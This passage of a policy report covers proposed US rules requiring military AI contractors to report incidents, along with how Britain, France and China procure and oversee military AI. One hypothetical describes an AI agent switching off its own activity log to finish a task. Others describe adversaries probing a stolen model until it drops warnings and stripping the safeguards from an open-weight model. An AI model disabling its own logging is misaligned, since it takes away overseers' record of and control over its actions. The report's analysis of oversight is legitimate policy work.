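Each company would certify at least every 90 days that this information was still accurate and complete. It would also have 72 hours to report a national security incident, such as stolen weights, and seven days to report a serious vulnerability or worrying behaviour by a model.

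The sponsors stress different dangers. Banks wants to stop insiders and foreign spies from stealing American technology. Gillibrand told Vincent that the Pentagon was deploying very powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails in place".

The bill also provides for voluntary security guidance, which Representative Ronny Jackson, a Texas Republican, had proposed in June. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) shows that Jackson's proposal would not have required contractors to adopt any safeguard. The Senate bill adds compulsory reporting. If Congress does not pass the bill, alone or as part of another bill, before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

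### A theft and a disobedient agent

Suppose a company with a covered contract notices at 9 a.m. on a Monday that someone has copied a very large file from its servers. At 9 a.m. on Wednesday, investigators confirm that the file held the weights of a model the department uses to summarise intelligence. The company has 72 hours from discovery to report the theft. The report is due on Thursday morning if the company discovered the theft when it noticed the copying, or on Saturday morning if discovery requires confirmation.

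An earlier bill, which Gillibrand introduced in June, is clearer. The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026) counts "credible evidence" of an attempted theft as an incident in itself, so the company would probably have to report by Thursday. Its report would have to cover, as far as the company knew, how the theft happened, what the thief took and how it might affect military operations. The department would then have seven days to notify the armed services committees.

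A foreign intelligence service with a stolen copy of a model could test thousands of documents on it until it found wording that made the model leave out a warning. It could then plant a document with that wording where American analysts would collect it. Reporting the theft quickly would let the department switch to another model or have people read the original documents, though it would not recover the weights.

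Unsafe behaviour is harder to report on time because the company has to decide whether it is "material", or serious enough to matter. Suppose a company certifies its disclosures on day 0. On day 10 it tests a new version of an agent that the department already uses, and in two of 500 trials the agent switches off its own activity log to finish a task. Under the October bill, the seven-day reporting period begins when the company discovers that the problem is material. If its engineers decide on day 50 that it is, the report is due on day 57.

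A company could delay reaching that conclusion to avoid reporting, but the 90-day certification limits the delay. On day 90 the company would have to certify that it had made all its disclosures, which should include the agent disabling its own log. An executive who signed the certification without mentioning this would be taking a bigger risk than one whose engineers were still studying the problem. But the department could still use the agent for 80 days without knowing what the vendor had seen.

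The June bill sets a stricter test. Its deadline starts when the company discovers behaviour that the department's guidance lists or that a reasonable person would think likely to be material. But it defines concerning behaviour very broadly, to include any large, undisclosed increase in a model's ability to hack or to automate research on more powerful AI. Nearly every new frontier model could meet that definition, so the department would receive a report with each major release, and its staff might miss the one about the disabled log.

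### Which suppliers the $100 million threshold covers

The number of companies covered depends heavily on what "worth" means. The table applies the two most likely meanings to the public figures.

| Supplier | Known AI deals | Covered if ceilings count? | Covered if only obligations count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $200 million ceiling with about $2 million obligated; $3.5 million training contract | Yes | No |
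| Google and xAI | $200 million ceiling each; about $2 million each obligated by August 2025 | Yes | No |
| Anthropic | $200 million ceiling with about $2 million obligated; the agreement collapsed | Only if past deals count | No |
| Palantir | Maven contract with a ceiling of nearly $1.3 billion | Yes, if Maven counts as an AI deal | Probably |
| Amazon, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Oracle and Reflection | Classified network agreements of unpublished value | Unknown | Unknown |
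| Twenty | Up to $12.6 million from Cyber Command | No | No |

If only obligations count, none of the four companies from the 2025 awards is above the threshold according to the public record, and the bill would miss the firms it seems designed to cover. The sponsors probably mean the ceiling to count. A rule based on the ceiling may still need careful drafting, because the federal procurement record for OpenAI's agreement omits that figure. An agency could also keep a supplier below the threshold by signing two $60 million agreements, unless the regulations add them together.

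Any reporting threshold based on contract value will miss some dangerous work. The company Twenty builds tools for attacking foreign networks, but its known contracts are far too small to meet such a threshold. Palantir's contracts are large enough, but Palantir does not train the language models in Maven and may not know who can access their weights. The June bill avoids both problems by dropping the dollar threshold and covering any company that develops or provides a frontier model for the department, including through an integration contract. The secretary would designate which models count.

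### Watching the vendor more than the military user

Every duty Vincent describes in the October bill falls on the contractor. The department would learn who can access a company's model weights, but Congress would learn nothing new about how officers use the model. This leaves a large gap in oversight on classified networks, where the vendor may not see any prompts. If a model there repeatedly misread intelligence reports, the military would probably notice first, and the vendor would have nothing to report.

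Gillibrand's June bill would apply to both AI contractors and the department. It labels some uses of AI "high-consequence", including support for lethal targeting and cyber operations with effects outside the department's own systems. Before the department began such a use, an under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff would have to confirm in writing that it had passed realistic tests and a legal review and kept adequate records. The department would also have to name the people accountable for it.

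The department would have to notify Congress 15 days before the first deployment, or within 48 hours afterwards in extraordinary circumstances. This requirement would apply to each "category" of use, not each model, so once the department had told Congress about AI support for targeting, it could probably replace Claude with Grok in Maven without notifying Congress again.

The June bill would also put into law much of what Anthropic tried to get by contract. It would ban most autonomous weapons, with exceptions such as supervised systems that defend bases and ships against incoming attacks. That exception would cover much of the warship example that Emil Michael used against Anthropic, as long as the guns fired at missiles or drones, not people. The bill would also forbid the department to use AI to track Americans in the United States or map their contacts, with exceptions for cyber defence,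 specific threats to the department and consent. It would separately bar the use of purchased data when the main purpose is to get around legal protections.

Gillibrand introduced the June bill alone. Her reporting rules reappeared in October with a Republican co-sponsor, but without the June bill's limits on the department. Lawmakers from both parties may find it easier to agree on protecting American technology from spies than on restricting how the military uses it.

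### Cuts to the department's own checks

The department needs staff to enforce rules on military use. The Senate draft of the 2027 act would give much of this work to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions. The office would have to ensure that autonomous systems perform as expected against an enemy who adapts. Yet the Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's request for the same year would cut the office's budget by two-thirds. The department had already cut most of its civilian-protection staff before the strike on the school in Minab.

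Hegseth's January memorandum on AI strategy is the clearest public statement of the department's priorities. In it, he argues that "speed wins" and that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He is arguing for haste in general and does not specifically defend the cuts. An independent test office can delay a useful weapon for months, and in a war people can die as a result. But AI models need testing more often than most weapons because vendors replace them so frequently. A department that wants to adopt new models quickly therefore needs more testers, or much faster tests.

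Congress has protected some of this capacity. Section 1507 of the 2026 act requires the secretary to send Congress a certification before eliminating certain cyber red teams that support operational testing. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), in its December 8 text, has sections on regional test hubs, the test office's deputy directors and access to the office's annual reports. None of these provisions would replace the lost money unless Congress also rejected the proposed budget cut.

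### Statute or contract?

The government argued against Anthropic that elected leaders should set the limits on military AI, which is also an argument for statutes. If contracts allow every lawful use, the law becomes the main limit on how the military uses AI, and gaps in the law matter much more than when vendors could add their own restrictions.

A statute also applies to every supplier. If Congress had written Anthropic's two limits into law, the department could not have avoided them by switching vendors. The law's text would also be public, whereas outsiders have seen only extracts from OpenAI's agreement for classified work.

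Contracts are much easier to change than statutes. OpenAI and the department added wording on surveillance within days of public criticism, while the fiscal 2027 act was still unfinished six months after the Senate committee approved its draft. A contract can also fit a particular job. A ban on acting without human approval may suit an agent that attacks foreign networks but be too strict for one that blocks suspicious connections for ten minutes. Basumallik and colleagues warn that detailed standards in a statute can quickly become outdated and hard to adjust. They suggest that any strict rules on autonomous weapons expire after one or two years, so that Congress has to revisit them.

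Vendors may also resist reporting duties. Mondaq's *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD*, a law firm's analysis of a House proposal, argues that contractors might hesitate to show the government unfinished models if they had to report every vulnerability. The D.C. Circuit's ruling makes this worry more serious because it let the department treat a model's refusals as evidence of a supply chain risk. A company that reported strange behaviour could therefore give officials grounds to exclude it. The reporting section of Gillibrand's June bill protects trade secrets but does not stop the department from using a report against the company that sent it. A rule against punishing prompt, honest reports would make companies more willing to send them, though the department would still need to be able to drop a plainly unsafe model.

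Congress can use both methods together. The June bill would require the department to put a reporting clause in every new frontier AI contract starting 30 days after enactment, and to add one to existing contracts within 90 days. Congress would set the minimum, and officials could add details for each job. The department could enforce the duty like any other contract term.

Enforcement would still depend on the department, which might overlook a late report from a company whose model it needed in a war. The FRONTIER Act, a July 2026 proposal for the whole AI industry, would instead let the US attorney general or participating states seek fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026). Very large developers would also have to hire licensed outside assessors with access to unredacted records. These assessors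 could examine how a company builds and protects its models, but would not oversee how the military uses them.

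## Britain, France and China: other ways to buy and oversee military AI

The Pentagon could replace Anthropic with other American companies, but most governments have to choose between a foreign supplier, a smaller national one and models that anyone can download. Britain relies on an American integrator for much of its military data analysis, and France has signed an agreement with a French model developer. Units of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) ask contractors to install models that Chinese companies have published.

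| | Britain | France | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the AI | Palantir, for data analysis | Mistral AI, with Airbus and others for some systems | State-owned arms groups, universities and many smaller companies |
| Type of contract | Three-year agreement, awarded without competition | Three-year framework agreement | Thousands of notices, mostly for small projects |
| Who can inspect the purchase | Parliament and the national auditor; anyone can request a redacted contract | The ministry's own AI agency, parliament and the national auditor | Military and party authorities; outsiders see only unclassified notices |
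| Main rules on use | A ministry policy on dependable AI, and general law | National law, because the EU's AI Act exempts military systems | Rules set by the military leadership |

All three states have also ratified Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Article 36 of the protocol requires them to check whether a new weapon would be illegal. This duty would not normally apply to software that only sorts intelligence reports.

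### Britain's direct award to Palantir

On December 30, 2025, the UK Ministry of Defence signed a £240.6 million agreement with Palantir, the maker of Maven, to run from April 2026 to March 2029. The ministry's notice, *MOD Palantir Enterprise Agreement* (2026), describes software and support for "live operational decision making", compatible with the Palantir systems of NATO and allied countries. It does not name any language model, so the public cannot tell from it whose models the platform uses.

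This was a direct award, in which an agency picks a supplier without inviting bids. Britain's Procurement Act 2023 allows this in certain circumstances. In an earlier notice with the same title, the UK Ministry of Defence said that, for technical reasons, there was only one possible supplier. UK Defence Journal's *MOD confirms Palantir contract was direct award* reports that defence minister Luke Pollard told Parliament there was no viable alternative and that the software had to stay compatible with existing systems.

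Compatibility is a real concern, because changing platforms could cut officers off from data they share with allies. But the ministry helped create the problem. The legal commentator emptycity notes in *Land and Expand* that Palantir's previous three-year contract, worth £75.2 million, was also a direct award. The new agreement costs more than three times as much. By 2029 the ministry will have more data and more trained staff on the platform, so the case for another direct award will be even stronger unless the ministry makes sure a rival could take over the data.

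Rivals had little time to object. The UK Ministry of Defence decided on the award on December 17, waited through a standstill of eight working days over Christmas, and signed on the day it ended. A company that sues during a standstill can usually stop the signing until a court rules or lifts the suspension. The government's separate deal with Palantir that September, reported in TechRadar's *Palantir to continue UK Ministry of Defense work in new three-year deal*, may also have discouraged challengers.

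British signals intelligence staff can use Anthropic's Mythos for cyber work, but another US export order like the one in June 2026 could cut off their access.

### Who checks the British agreement

A former defence procurement minister raised the agreement in the House of Commons on February 10, 2026, six weeks after the ministry signed it, according to Westminster Brief's *Ministry of Defence*. The MP did so through an urgent question, which requires a minister to answer in public but cannot undo a contract. The MP asked why British firms short of orders had not been allowed to compete, and said ministers had given no meaningful answers about whether Peter Mandelson, the sacked ambassador to Washington, had influenced defence contracts.

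The National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament, can examine the Ministry of Defence's papers and judge whether a purchase was good value. It may not block the purchase or question the policy behind it. Unlike the US Government Accountability Office, it does not hear bidders' protests, so rival companies must take their challenges to the High Court.

In some ways the British public can see more of the ministry's Palantir contract than the American public could see of the four $200 million agreements. The ministry published the price, the dates, the legal grounds and the measures it will use to judge Palantir. It also promised to release a redacted contract on request 90 days after the award, whereas The Intercept had to sue for OpenAI's contracts. The ministry will report every three months on whether the platform is available, how fast Palantir responds to problems,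 whether it meets each programme's requirements and whether it keeps its social commitments, such as creating jobs. None of these measures explicitly covers how often the software misleads an analyst, though the unpublished programme requirements might.

The ministry's rules for using AI are in the UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), an internal directive. Its cover note calls for adopting AI "at pace" while assuring Parliament and the public that the ministry is doing so safely. According to AGORA's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, a summary in a database of AI rules, the ministry's use of AI must comply with national and international law and follow five principles:

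- human centricity, meaning attention to the effects on people;
- responsibility;
- understanding;
- reducing bias and harm;
- reliability.

The directive mainly binds the ministry, so officials must write its requirements into contracts if they want suppliers such as Palantir to meet them. Officials can also rewrite the directive without asking Parliament. Its second part, a toolkit for assessing ethical risks, is not public.

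The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) covers officials' first year under the directive. By then, each major defence organisation had appointed a senior officer responsible for compliance, the UK Defence Journal reports. This gives Parliament someone to question, but these officers work for the organisations whose AI they oversee. *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (Cockburn and Farrow, 2026) found practical difficulties in applying the directive's requirements. A principle such as "understanding" is hard to test when an integrator can replace the language model every few months.

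Parliament has also examined military AI more broadly. A House of Lords committee published a report on AI in weapons, "Proceed with Caution", and the UK Government replied in *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024). The government has to answer such reports but does not have to follow their recommendations.

General British law gives firmer protection in intelligence work. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a judicial commissioner must approve most warrants for hacking and bulk data collection by the intelligence agencies. The act regulates the agencies' conduct whichever AI model they use, but does not require anyone to test the model.

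### France's agreement with Mistral

France has taken a more national approach. In March 2025 its defence AI agency, AMIAD, signed a memorandum of understanding with the French AI company Mistral to work towards what the French Ministry of the Armed Forces called a strategic partnership. A framework agreement followed on December 16, 2025. It lasts three years, according to Army Recognition's *France deploys Mistral AI across military to accelerate operational decision making*.

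A framework agreement sets the terms on which different parts of an organisation can place orders later. The Star's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* (2026) reports that the bodies able to use Mistral's models, software and services include the armed forces, the ministry's directorates, the Atomic Energy Commission and the state aerospace research office. Like the ceiling on an American contract, the agreement does not show how much any of them will buy.

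The main attraction of a national supplier is control. *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* (Marchandon, 2026) quotes a statement that the models will run "on France's own infrastructure". An installed copy would keep working if Mistral's service failed, and the American government could not cut France off by giving Mistral an order like the one it gave Anthropic in June.

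France also wants AI it can adapt. Mistral AI's *Through AMIAD, the French Ministry of Defense is advancing research with Mistral* (2026) lists joint research on robotics, automation, embedded systems (software built into equipment) and models that handle images as well as text. This work is easier for a developer whose engineers can get French security clearances and work beside the military.

The choice also has drawbacks. American companies make the strongest public models, so French analysts may have to accept weaker ones. American companies also design most of the chips that run large models, so France would still depend on the United States for hardware. And if the armed forces build all their tools around Mistral, they will depend on a single company much as the Pentagon once depended on Anthropic. The agreement does not require this, and Janes reports that AMIAD is also working with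 Airbus under a contract for military information systems.

AMIAD manages the agreement with Mistral. According to an instruction published by the French Ministry of the Armed Forces, AMIAD's director reports to an executive committee that includes the armed forces minister as chair, and the chief of the defence staff and the head of the arms procurement agency as permanent members. This gives AMIAD more direct access to senior leaders than a purchasing office would normally have.

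But AMIAD also builds its own AI systems and puts them into service on a large scale, while supervising and coordinating all the ministry's AI projects, according to AASSDN's *AMIAD, une agence clé pour l’IA de défense*. Engineers who build systems are well placed to spot a weak proposal from a company, but they have less reason to expose a weakness in their own work. Emil Michael's office in the Pentagon has a similar conflict of interest over Maven. In France the outside checks are parliament, which votes on the defence budget, and the Cour des comptes, the national auditor, but neither has to approve the choice of a model.

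### What the EU AI Act leaves to national law

The EU's AI Act (2024) does not apply to AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whoever uses them. EU lawmakers wrote in the act's preamble that they excluded these systems mainly because the EU treaties leave national security to the member states and because they considered international law a better framework for regulating lethal force.

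The exemption depends on a system's purpose, regardless of who buys it. The French navy's hydrographic service, which can also use Mistral's models, serves both warships and civilian shipping. An assistant used only to plan submarine routes would be exempt, but the act would apply if the service used the same assistant to write safety warnings for merchant ships. The act's strictest duties, however, cover only certain high-risk uses.

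Mistral also has duties under the act for the general-purpose models it sells in the EU, such as documenting how they work, and these duties still apply when it sells one of those models to the armed forces. A version that Mistral built only for the ministry would probably fall outside the act, so models made specifically for military use would get the least scrutiny under EU law.

Any rules therefore have to come from national law. In French intelligence work, the prime minister authorises surveillance techniques after an independent commission, the CNCTR, gives its opinion. As in Britain, this regulates how agencies collect information, not how well a model interprets it. No EU rule requires France to test a targeting model before using it or to tell the public that it exists. The act does not restrict Britain's armed forces either, since Britain has left the EU.

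### What Chinese procurement notices show

The PLA publishes many of its unclassified procurement requests and contract awards online. Researchers at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) have used these records to study purchases that China's government rarely discusses elsewhere. *Harnessed Lightning*, an early CSET study, found 343 contracts for AI equipment in a sample of more than 66,000 procurement records from 2020.

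McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*, analysed 2,857 contract award notices from January 2023 to December 2024. They counted anything that supports AI or autonomous systems, including drones and data processing, so language models account for only part of the total. The 2,090 notices that listed a price totalled $535.5 million, less than half the ceiling of the American Maven contract. Secret purchases could be much larger.

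The notices name 1,560 winners. McFaul and colleagues looked more closely at the 338 that had won at least twice:

| Kind of supplier | Total value of priced contracts | Average contract |
|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Companies that report no state ownership | $100.8 million | $170,048 |
| Universities and research institutes | $43.4 million | $161,438 |

Companies that report no state ownership made up almost three-quarters of these suppliers and won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups. One of the most successful was iFlytek Digital, which won 20, including one for a speech translation system. The PLA is buying from beyond its traditional arms industry, but state-owned companies still get most of the money. Some of the companies that report no state ownership may have undisclosed state ties.

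The PLA appears to be making more AI purchases. It published 1,039 AI award notices from May to December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, an increase of 20%, although McFaul and colleagues give it as 16%. They could not compare full years because notices from the first four months of 2023 were missing.

*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined more than 9,000 PLA requests for proposals from the same two years. For cyber work, the PLA sought tools to find hidden ways into software and a defensive platform that would lure intruders into decoy systems and trace them back to their source. Many projects had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests that units were experimenting. But many requests required bidders to have been in business for at least three years, which shut out some of the start-ups the PLA might want to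 attract.

Procurement requests and contract awards show what a unit wanted and which supplier it chose, but not whether the product worked or whether anyone used it. The evidence is also hard to check. Probasco and colleagues do not cite individual requests, partly because the documents are no longer online. The Taipei Times (2025) reports that Reuters could not verify all the PLA tenders for DeepSeek's models in a study by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank.

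In China, the military and the Communist Party oversee these purchases. Under the country's Data Security Law, the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, writes the rules for protecting military data. China has no independent auditor or opposition party to publish a critical report. The PLA's newspaper has long maintained that AI cannot replace commanders, but this assurance is much weaker than a law, and Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, doubts that the military can keep it.

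### Open-weight models and the vendor's consent

A military that uses an open-weight model doesn't need a contract with the developer. It can copy the weights to its own servers, keep those servers off the internet and train the model further on secret records. Anthropic could have refused to supply the Pentagon with its next model, but a developer that publishes its weights cannot withhold them from one customer. The developer's licence might forbid military use, but to enforce it the developer would have to discover a breach on a closed network and then find a court willing to act against the military.

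The PLA has asked for open-weight models for cyber operations, data analysis and research. McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, describe three requests from 2025:

- In March a unit in Anhui province wanted a cyber training range that used DeepSeek and other models for "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration".
- In May a laboratory wanted 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which are under American export controls, to run DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen for research on electromagnetic and infrared signals.
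- In August a unit wanted a DeepSeek system to translate documents, extract information, analyse flight paths and compare images.

Later requests show the appeal of working offline more clearly. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), citing a congressional investigation, reports that in May 2026 the PLA asked for comments on a project to run four Chinese model families on an internal network with no internet access. It also reports a cyber range request, dated July 10, that uses the same two phrases about attack and penetration as the request McFaul and Bresnick describe, so they and the investigators may be describing the same project. The investigators did not identify any live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

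A military that uses free model weights still needs contractors to supply the servers and connect the model to its data. The Jamestown study *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) found that private companies had won most of the contracts for this work. It also found dozens of requests for DeepSeek-based tools in six months, on a platform that posts about 25,000 notices a day.

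Cheung and Lau cite Chinese military researchers who warn that DeepSeek's largest model is too big for small drones and that a more compact one sometimes assigns targets too aggressively. Others criticise tests with samples too small to support firm conclusions. A military that avoids the vendor's terms also has to do its own safety testing.

The independence from vendors that open weights provide probably matters less in China than elsewhere. A Chinese company would find it hard to refuse the PLA, and the National Intelligence Law requires companies to support state intelligence work. Open weights matter more to governments that have no leading AI company of their own or whose suppliers can refuse them.

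Developers have only partial control even over closed models. Chinese military researchers have trained domestic systems on answers from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to a Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents (AsiaOne, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, 2026). The security company Recorded Future (2025) judged it very likely that the PLA and China's defence industry had used both closed and open models, including foreign ones, to build intelligence tools.

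McFaul and Bresnick argue that restricting chip exports would slow the PLA because it relies on models from commercial laboratories, many of which were trained on American-designed chips. This is reasonable for future models, but chip controls cannot remove model weights that have already been downloaded. They also acknowledge that public notices do not show how widely the PLA uses American chips.

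Open-weight models are now good enough at hacking to undermine access lists like Anthropic's. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), reporting on the same congressional investigation, cites an American developer's finding that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu can build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview only five months earlier. The committee adds that anyone can remove the safeguards from Zhipu's model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

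A British or French cyber unit could use Zhipu's model without permission from Anthropic or the US government, but it would first have to consider whether the model contains hidden behaviour. IANS reports that the congressional investigators had "moderate confidence" in a channel between Zhipu and a PLA cyber intelligence unit. They based this on several visits to Zhipu's headquarters by people linked to the PLA unit, but did not report what the visitors discussed.
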